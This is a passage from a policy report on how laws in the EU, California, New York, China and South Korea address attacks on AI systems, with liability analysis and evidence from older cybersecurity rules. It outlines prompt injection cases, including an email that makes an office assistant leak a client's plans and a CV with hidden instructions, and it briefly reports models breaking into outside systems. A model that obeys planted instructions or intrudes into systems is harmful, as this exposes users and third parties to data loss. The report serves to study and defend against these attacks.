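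Some critics of self-regulation would keep the companies' standards and add enforcement. At the 2026 G7 summit, AI executives proposed a joint system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to agree, provided that officials and civil society took part and the resulting standards were binding. The Accord also says that turning its steps into law may make sense.

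Regulators could enforce some of ETSI's provisions sooner than others. An inspector could enforce the rule on training data almost immediately, by checking whether a developer has a record of where its data came from. The permissions rule would take more judgement, but an inspector could compare what an agent can access with what its job requires. Regulators would have to define the duty to "withstand" attacks before anyone could fairly enforce it.

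## Binding laws and legislative proposals

Governments have made some of this advice compulsory, but the laws cover some attacks much better than others. The laws in force in December 2026 mainly protect the weights of the largest models and require companies to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act will also require AI systems to resist manipulation, but only from December 2027 and only for uses it classes as high-risk. An ordinary AI office assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email falls outside most of these rules.

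### The EU's duty to resist manipulation

The high-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. Article 15 of the AI Act, quoted in a guide for companies by Spain's AI supervisor AESIA (2025), requires such systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a job applicant who hides instructions to the recruiter's software in a CV is trying to alter the software's output.

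The Spanish guide is not binding, but it shows how a regulator may read the article. AESIA counts employees with inappropriate access as unauthorised third parties, and warns that even legitimate users may attack a system. On that reading, the article covers an insider who rewrites a system prompt, as well as some jailbreaks. The guide advises providers to list everyone who can access the system, limit what each person may do, and tell buyers about the system's weaknesses. In one of its examples, the provider of a workplace attendance system reviews its security every quarter and hires an outside auditor every year.

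Like the voluntary European standard EN 304 223, Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no pass mark. A provider must declare how accurate its system is, but need not declare how often attacks on it succeed. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but this requirement does not mention cybersecurity.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. It did so because delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

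The delay will have effects even after the duties start, because systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems lose this exemption in August 2030, but private ones can keep it indefinitely. Kurakin and colleagues found that an unchanged model becomes easier to hijack as attackers get better models, so the exemption covers some of the systems most likely to need attention. It also gives providers a reason not to redesign old products.

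Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* puts the maximum fine for violating the article at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The lower of the two figures is the limit for small and medium-sized companies and, since July, for somewhat larger ones.

### Security duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the same Act is already in force. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the developer's four duties. The developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

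The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the Act, helps to interpret "adequate". It mentions theft, accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Following it would make it harder for intruders to steal the weights or alter stored training data, but would do little about poisoned data that the developer itself collects from the open web. The required attack tests also target systemic risks, and a regulator might not consider an assistant leaking one firm's drawings to be a systemic risk.

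According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), these duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and, in serious cases, request a model's withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

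The office sent its first formal questions within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably right, because he represents model developers and followed the process first-hand.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received questions, and linked these to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems. Mondaq explains that the letters to those companies concerned copyright and summaries of training data, so the number overstates the attention to security. A separate set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the Commission has not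 identified the companies that received it. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Such requests come before any formal investigation, and Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to begin with technical discussions, so it may be some time before anyone learns what protection it considers adequate.

### Reporting exploited flaws in Europe

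The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices, whether or not they use AI. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due within a month. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of turnover. The Act's wider requirements for secure design start in December 2027.

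These duties are meant for events like the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026, which put hostile code on customers' computers. If LiteLLM's product falls within the Act, the company had to send its first warning within a day of learning about the attack. EchoLeak would not have triggered the duty, because only the researchers who found it are known to have exploited it. An assistant offered only as an online service may fall outside the Act, which mainly covers products that customers install.

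The reports go to a national response team, which normally shares them with its counterparts in other countries. A 2026 regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2026), specifies when a team may delay sharing for security reasons. Delay is sensible when a fix isn't ready, because every additional recipient could leak the flaw. But during the delay, a company in one country may keep using a vulnerable assistant while officials in another know about the flaw.

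A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements also counts as meeting the security part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's formal declaration covers that part. The European Union restated this rule in July to make it easier to find. The rule saves companies a second assessment, but how well it protects against manipulation depends on whether assessors look for planted instructions as well as ordinary software flaws.

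### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights against theft and tampering by outsiders or its own staff. The company chooses the protections, but it may not make materially false statements about whether it follows them. It may redact details from the published framework that would help attackers.

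The reporting duty is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft or alteration of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied an unreleased model and removed its safety training, the developer would not have to report it under that heading until someone was hurt. Critical safety incidents also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property. Judging by the published facts, none of the manipulation cases described earlier would qualify.

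Late amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The maximum is now 1 million dollars per violation, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with 500 million dollars in revenue, and far less for the largest developers. A fine of 3 percent of revenue under the EU's law would be at least 15 times as large.

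New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it, too, reserves its heaviest duties for large developers. The act mostly follows California's wording, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) adds that a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to require a report. This threshold matters for attacks on AI because a company may suspect for weeks that someone has tampered with a model before it can prove it.

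New York's lawmakers made substantial concessions to get the RAISE Act passed. The original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul's office announced fines of $1 million and $3 million when she signed the first version in December 2025. The final Act also omits outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules. That department has long regulated banks' cybersecurity, so it may scrutinize the security of model weights more closely than the Act itself does.

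Both laws face opposition from the federal government. IAPP describes a White House order meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court might strike one down, and the threat may discourage other states from passing similar laws.

### The federal order, China and South Korea

President Trump's June 2026 order on access to models before release is formally much weaker than either state law. It sets up the voluntary framework that Hickok criticised for its secrecy, and it doesn't require companies to hand over a model or punish those that decline. Companies may still find it hard to refuse a government that also controls their exports. Early access could reveal a jailbreak or a backdoor in the model, but not how safely customers will later connect the model to their email.

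China regulates AI services that companies offer to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to use lawful sources of training data and improve the data's quality. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. A national standard in effect since November 2025 adds detail on data sources and malicious inputs, although much of China's regulatory system for AI exists to control political content in AI output. Separate rules from the same month require network operators to report relatively serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, about 1.4 million dollars.

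South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and hiring, must manage risks and arrange human supervision. These duties could cover manipulation, but the law doesn't set out defences against particular attacks. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), a small sum for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

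### Proposals for further rules

MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) anticipated much of the later debate. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, wanted AI components to meet both ordinary software security requirements and AI-specific ones. It also warned that complex systems fail more often because of how their parts interact than because one part breaks, and suggested that regulators test those interactions. This concern applies to AI agents assembled from separate tools.

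For testing, MITRE proposed an "assurance case" before deployment, with a specific claim about a system, evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. The supplier of the architecture firm's assistant might claim that no outside email can cause a file to leave the firm without an employee's approval. Its evidence would include the permission settings and the results of attacks by skilled testers. An auditor could then test that claim directly, which is harder to do with a general promise of robustness.

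The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would make government testing compulsory for the largest models. Developers would have to join a programme at the Department of Energy before releasing a model, or pay at least 1 million dollars a day. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would give officials access that they can only request under the June order. But the tests would take place before release, and many of the worst weaknesses appear only when customers add tools and data.

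The bill is close to a licensing system, because a company could not lawfully release a model without taking part. MITRE opposed a single licensing agency for AI and preferred to extend the work of existing regulators. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would handle AI in medical software. MITRE also advised against rules that cover only large technology companies. Under its approach, officials who understand hospitals and banks would oversee the AI agents used there. The approach would do little for the architecture firm, because no regulator is responsible for office email assistants.

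Better incident reporting would probably help most with the shortage of evidence about real attacks. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but its definition of an incident excludes nearly all the events that researchers would want to count. Schwarcz and Wolff propose making reporting compulsory. MITRE pointed to the aviation industry's system for sharing safety data as a possible model. A useful report on a manipulated agent would record what the model had read, which tools it used, and which protections were in place, because a count of incidents can't show what caused them.

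Governments can also set security requirements as customers. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 directed the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering dangers such as poisoned data and tampering, and to write them into contracts. This reaches suppliers without a new regulator, and a supplier that improves its product for the Pentagon may well sell the same version to other customers. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, January 2026) proposed new EU rules on cybersecurity certification and the security of technology supply chains. The proposal isn't specific to AI, but public buyers could require AI suppliers to hold the certificates.

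### Who pays when an agent obeys a stranger?

Suppose a stranger's email makes an architecture firm's AI assistant send a client's confidential laboratory plans to an outside address. The assistant logs in with the firm's own password, so the mail server's records show an ordinary, authorised message. The client spends $500,000 redesigning the building's security. The stranger is legally responsible but will probably never be found.

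The client will turn to the firm because they have a contract. The firm's position is weaker because the login was valid and the firm itself gave the assistant permission to send files. If the contract promised confidentiality, the firm will usually have broken it, whatever tool it was using. The Air Canada ruling suggests that a court would reject the defence that the assistant acted on its own. California's AB 316 rules out a similar defence for companies that develop, modify or use AI.

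If the contract doesn't settle the matter, the client may have to show that the firm was careless. American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In a simplified form, leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B<\Delta p\times L$$

Here *B* is the yearly cost of the precaution, *Δp* is how much it lowers the yearly chance of the loss, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that requiring an employee to approve attachments to new addresses would cost the firm 3,000 dollars a year in staff time and lower the yearly chance of this leak from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected saving is 7,500 dollars a year, which is more than the cost, so the firm should have required approval. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but published work on prompt injection makes it increasingly hard to argue that no one could have foreseen the danger.

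After paying, the firm may try to recover the money from the supplier. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the firm pays $6,000 a year for the assistant, that cap would leave it with almost the entire loss. The firm would have a better case if the supplier had hidden a known weakness or switched off a standard protection by default.

A claim against the model's developer is even harder. Every model sometimes follows planted instructions, so a single failure doesn't prove that this one was defective. The firm would do better to show that the developer left out a practical safeguard that competitors used. Comparative tests could help, since attackers in the 2026 competition succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. The firm would also need a record of what the assistant read.

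Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and courts consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim by blaming an attacker who exploited the defect. The directive would help someone whose hijacked home assistant destroyed an archive of family photographs, but not the architecture firm or its client, because it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

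The valid credentials would matter even more if the assistant had paid a false invoice. Under US commercial law, a bank can generally charge a business customer for a payment that passed an agreed and commercially reasonable security check, if the bank acted in good faith. Because the check only verifies which account placed the order, a payment could pass even if a stranger's email had prompted the assistant to make it.

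In most of these situations, the firm pays first and often pays the most. This is partly reasonable, because the firm decided what the assistant could reach. But the supplier knows more about the assistant's weaknesses and could correct a bad default setting for every customer at once. A law could move some of the loss to the supplier by limiting liability caps, requiring it to keep records, or presuming a defect when the supplier leaves out a standard protection. Another Senate bill from September 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would let victims sue under federal product liability rules for AI, but like the testing bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

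How courts treat the missing stranger also affects incentives. In some American states, each defendant pays only for its own share of the blame. If a court assigned 60 percent of the blame to the stranger, nobody would pay that part, and the firm and supplier together would pay only 40 percent of the loss. In the earlier invented example, the developer had to bear half of all losses before security spending was worthwhile, so bearing even the full 40 percent would not be enough.

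### The objection that nobody can fully prevent these attacks

Opponents of binding rules can argue that a law should not demand what engineers don't know how to build. Prompt injection has no complete fix, and adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. If "resilient" meant immune, Article 15 would ban every high-risk system that runs on a language model and reads outside text. If regulators ignored the word, companies would face a duty nobody expected them to meet, and officials could choose whom to punish.

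The objection is right about immunity, but Article 15 doesn't have to be read as requiring it. Security measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* places the Act's requirements within a proportional approach to risk and calls for further guidance on applying it. Without such guidance, a cautious company may overspend, while a careless one may decide that very little is appropriate.

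The EU has already written a more precise version of such a duty. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and the provider must respond when it learns that an attempt has succeeded. One successful jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that a provider violated the ban, but ignoring a jailbreak that has been widely shared might be evidence of a violation.

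Lawmakers could treat planted instructions the same way, by regulating what a company does rather than whether an attack ever succeeds. They could require tests by people who revise their attacks, with a minimum number of hours and tries. They could also require suppliers to publish the results, so that buyers could compare how many tries each model withstood. Limits on access are even easier to check, because an inspector doesn't need to predict the model's behaviour.

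One weakness of this reply is that companies can treat testing as paperwork. LiteLLM had most of the right protections on paper in October. Access limits also don't help when the user needs an agent that reads mail from strangers, opens private files and sends messages. Lawmakers must then accept some risk, require human approval for certain actions, or forbid the use. Approval is a reasonable default for payments and confidential files but would be excessive for routine replies.

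A "state of the art" standard becomes stricter as defences improve, without new legislation, but regulators may confuse it with whatever most companies do. Judge Learned Hand addressed that problem in 1932, when he held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but they were cheap and would have let the crews hear storm warnings. A court or regulator could reason similarly about an agent with unlimited credentials, even if most of the industry gave its agents the same access.

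### Which duties cover which attacks

The table covers the European and American laws. "In force" means the duty applied by 5 December 2026. Article 15 applies from December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Attack | Duty in force | Duty still to come | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Article 55: protect the most capable models, including their datasets | Article 15: prevent and detect poisoning in high-risk systems | No general duty to record where each training document came from |
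| Theft or alteration of weights | Article 55; SB 53: publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights | RAISE Act, January 2027 | California requires no report of a theft that injures nobody |
| Supply-chain attack | Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Cyber Resilience Act: secure design, December 2027; Article 15 | Some online services fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act |
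| Indirect prompt injection | Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited flaws in covered products | Article 15, for high-risk systems | Most office assistants have no specific duty to resist it, and Article 15 sets no pass mark |
| Memory poisoning | The same reporting duty, if the attack exploits a flaw in a covered product | Article 15, for high-risk systems | No specific duty to show users what an assistant has saved |
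| Jailbreak | Article 55: test for systemic risks; EU ban on certain sexual images: maintain reasonable safeguards | Article 15, on AESIA's broad reading | No required level of resistance for most other harmful requests |
| Adversarial examples | Article 55, if they create a systemic risk | Article 15 names them directly | Private systems sold before the start date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly |

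## Evidence on whether security rules change behaviour

Most AI security laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Bengio and colleagues concluded this in February 2026, and several of the main duties have still not taken effect. The closest evidence comes from companies' voluntary promises and older cybersecurity rules. It suggests that rules can modestly improve security, especially when companies must report to a regulator or take steps an inspector can check. None of it shows that a rule can make a model better at resisting planted instructions.

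### Scores for the 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight promises from AI companies, including one to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no questions, based on the wording of the promises, to score the 16 companies that eventually signed. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed 76 percent of the time, and settled the other scores in discussion with their co-authors.

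The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on weight security. The three questions on it covered whether a company kept its weights in a suitably secure environment, had a programme for detecting insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. The average for weight security is 17 percent in the paper's abstract but 23 percent in its results section. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the paper lists among the companies with no points but gives full marks in the tables. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security.

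A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to protect them but not to publish how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores can also be too generous. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio even though they had no models that produce either.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's existing practices fitted the promises better. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can't check such promises than that companies broke them.

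### Early signs from California and the EU

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives outsiders more to check. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to generate the evidence that lawmakers lack. It also treats basic questions, such as how detailed the frameworks should be, as ones California still has to decide.

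The first public accusation came about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation. The disputed safeguards were meant to stop a model misbehaving on its own, so even a ruling against OpenAI would reveal little about protection from outside attackers.

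A company can also revise its framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' frameworks and compared the changes with the developers' explanations. When developers published explanations, they did not describe 64 percent of the significant changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, they did not mention even the general kind of commitment involved. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For example, Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance document, and its account of the revision did not connect the commitments to that document.

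Developers failed to identify 60 percent of the changes in revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in those made afterwards. This is weak evidence about the law, because the comparison covers only three revisions before and five after, and AI models did much of the classifying. But the result isn't surprising, because neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires a list of every change. SB 53 requires developers to justify a significant revision within 30 days, and the EU code requires signatories to explain how and why their framework changed. A developer could comply with both and still leave readers unaware that it had dropped a security commitment.

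The state laws have at least affected what companies publish. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, so companies may be able to comply without changing much. Illinois's annual independent audits, which National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports will be required from January 2028, should provide better evidence.

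### Breach-notification laws

Laws that require companies to tell people about stolen personal data have a longer record. California passed the first, and 45 American states had one by the end of 2009. Because states adopted the laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made this comparison using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 percent.

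The estimate depends on the data used. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Schneier describes an earlier version of the study, which used data to 2007 and found a fall of only 2 percent. It is also not entirely clear what fell by 6.1 percent, because the complaints covered identity theft of every kind. In the study's abstract, the figure refers to theft caused by breaches, while in Kansas City Fed (2016) it refers to identity theft in general. According to the abstract, breaches caused up to 35 percent of known identity theft. At that share, the abstract's reading implies a fall of about 2 percent in all identity theft, and the Kansas City Fed's implies a fall of about 17 percent in theft caused by breaches.

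The main rival explanation is that states passed laws when identity theft was unusually high, and that it would have fallen anyway. In an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. They also accounted for other laws, such as those letting people freeze their credit records. However, they could not tell whether any effect came from companies improving their security to avoid an embarrassing announcement or from customers protecting themselves after receiving a letter. Only the first would show that the laws changed companies' behaviour.

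Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether companies have reason to fear announcing a data breach. In 2014, thieves stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot. The researchers compared sales at 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with sales at 114 stores that had no Lowe's that close. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's. The researchers found no such difference over the 11 weeks from the announcement.

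That does not rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error on sales was roughly 18 percent in either direction. The data on visits are more informative, because they make a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. But this was one breach at one retailer, and companies choosing an AI supplier may be less forgiving than retail customers.

The details of the law also seem to matter. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states to estimate what would have happened without the law. Basic duties to notify customers had small effects, but a duty to notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10 percent. Laws that covered low-risk breaches raised reports by 4 percent, possibly because people who receive too many warnings start to ignore them, or because the letters prompted more victims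 to complain. The 10 percent fall may also have another explanation, since states that involve their regulators may pursue fraud more actively in other ways.

### Certification under Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to encourage five basic security controls, including keeping software up to date and limiting access to accounts and data. Organisations can apply for a certificate to show they have these controls. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. A UK government minister said in 2024 that such data "prove" the scheme works.

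The 92 percent difference in insurance claims doesn't prove that certification reduces them, because careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate. If organisations that choose to certify had always made claims at a rate of 0.2 percent a year, and the rest at 2.5 percent, the difference would be 92 percent without certification having any effect. The figure also comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. An organisation that gets insurance automatically may forget that it can claim, while one that buys a policy may do so because it expects trouble.

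Selection effects would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap, so the controls probably prevent some claims. A better test would follow the same organisations before and after certification, or compare suppliers whose customers required a certificate with similar suppliers whose customers did not. The government says organisations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving those suppliers, but they may also choose suppliers more carefully.

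The government also commissioned an independent review, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to CyberSmart (2024), a security vendor, 80 percent of the review's respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, and 69 percent said they had become more competitive since certification. These are opinions from organisations that had already paid for a certificate, so they are weaker evidence than claims data.

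Certification is voluntary, and few organisations have joined the scheme. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* counted just over 31,000 certified organisations in early 2024, out of more than 5 million eligible. Even if certification itself prevented 92 percent of claims, and certified organisations were otherwise typical, the scheme would have reduced claims across the economy by only about 0.6 percent.

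### Network-security and product-security laws

Britain and the EU also have laws that require security directly. Since 2018, operators of essential services such as electricity and transport have had to take appropriate precautions and report serious incidents. Since April 2024, British law has banned manufacturers from selling consumer smart devices with a shared default password.

These laws are harder to evaluate because each took effect for all the companies it covered at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. If successful attacks later became rarer, the cause might be better software or fear of ransomware rather than the law. The UK government forecasts that its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the network rules, will improve national security greatly and reduce costs for business.

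Researchers could still compare operators just above and just below the size at which the duties begin. To test the password ban, they could buy devices made before and after it and try to log in. That would show whether manufacturers had obeyed the ban, but not whether households suffered fewer attacks.

Counting reported incidents would be a misleading way to judge whether any of these laws work. Romanosky and colleagues point out that known breaches rise after a notification law because companies can no longer keep them quiet. Reports will probably also rise when AI developers have to report attacks, and that would not show that the rules had failed.

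### Costs, small firms and paperwork

A firm can justify some spending on security even if no law requires it. The UK government puts the average cost of a significant cyber incident at £195,000. A firm that spends £2,000 a year on basic controls would break even if they lowered its yearly chance of such an incident by about one percentage point. The return is much worse if most of the money goes on forms and consultants, or if the firm already had the controls.

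Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. A $50,000 audit takes 5 percent of a company's annual revenue if it earns $1 million, but 0.01 percent if it earns $500 million. The American laws on frontier models largely avoid this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not, because its duty to resist manipulation will apply to small suppliers of recruitment software as well as large ones.

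Large companies may welcome rules that their rivals find expensive. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for California to strengthen it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought this could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. A self-interested proposal may still be a good one, but regulators should ask what each new duty would cost a smaller developer.

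Notification laws burden both companies and consumers. Companies must follow the rules of every state where an affected customer lives, and people at little risk may go to the trouble of freezing their credit. Romanosky's draft also describes Lenard and Rubin's objection that businesses already bore most of the cost of identity theft, about 90 percent by one estimate, and so had enough reason to prevent it. But the business that pays is often not the one that lost the data, as when a shop leaks card numbers and a bank refunds the victims.

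Penalties can also be too small to make companies disclose what they would rather hide. A California law on disclosing training data carries civil penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer might rationally ignore this law if disclosure would expose it to larger copyright or privacy claims. A company whose assistant has leaked a client's files faces a similar choice, since reporting the leak would give the client evidence for a lawsuit.

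More spending on security does not always bring fewer breaches. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which security investment was associated with fewer breaches at less digitalised organisations but more at highly digitalised ones. Those researchers suggested that skilled attackers use such investments as hints when they choose targets. Another explanation may be that the companies under heaviest attack spend the most. In either case, a regulator that checked only a company's security budget or list of controls could easily misjudge how secure the company was, as it would have at LiteLLM before the October attack.

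### What carries over to AI

Of the existing security rules, those on access control carry over best to AI. An AI agent's password works like an employee's, and a stolen key is useless once it is cancelled, however skilled the thief. Inspectors can ask for a list of active keys and check who holds each one, what it opens and when it expires. Cyber Essentials already covers similar controls, so its record is relevant, even if the 92 percent figure exaggerates the benefit. But the scheme is aimed at common attacks, so its results are a poor guide to whether a developer can stop a foreign intelligence agency from stealing its model weights.

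Incident reporting rules should partly carry over to AI. Kesari's results support sending reports to a regulator and excluding trivial cases, though California's threshold for AI incidents also excludes nearly all non-trivial ones. A bigger problem is that companies can't report incidents they don't notice. Home Depot apparently learned of its breach from a journalist after several months. Banks can trace the fraudulent payments that stolen card numbers lead to, but a hijacked AI assistant may leave no such trail, so a duty to report would need a duty to keep records.

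Prompt injection is much less like these older problems. Cyber Essentials requires measures with a known effect. Installing an update, for example, removes the flaw it was written to fix. No filter or training method removes the vulnerability to prompt injection, so a company could pass its inspection and still fall victim the next day to an email with new wording.

Older rules are more relevant to limiting the damage from attacks, because an inspector can check an assistant's permissions as easily as an employee's. The evidence on access control gives more reason to expect that rules can reduce *L*, the average loss from a successful attack in the earlier formula for harm, than that they can reduce *p* by making models harder to fool.

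Disclosure might still give developers a reason to make their models more resistant to attack. Romanosky's draft cites a study in which restaurants that had to disclose their hygiene quality became cleaner, and fewer people fell ill from their food. Diners could see how clean a restaurant was before choosing it, whereas Home Depot's customers learned of a breach only after shopping there and had no simple way to tell whether Lowe's was safer. Publishing how well competing AI assistants resist new attacks would be more like publishing hygiene grades, although attackers can study the tests and adapt to them, a problem restaurant inspections don't have.

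Researchers will also need a new way to measure the effects of AI laws. The identity-theft studies could compare states because victims in different states lived under different laws. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so any improvement prompted by California's law would also reach customers in Texas, and comparing the two states would show no effect. The EU's exemption for older high-risk systems allows a better comparison. After December 2027, testers could try the same attacks on recruitment systems that went on sale shortly before and shortly after the deadline. They would have to account for newer systems running on better models, and for careless suppliers rushing to sell before the rules applied.
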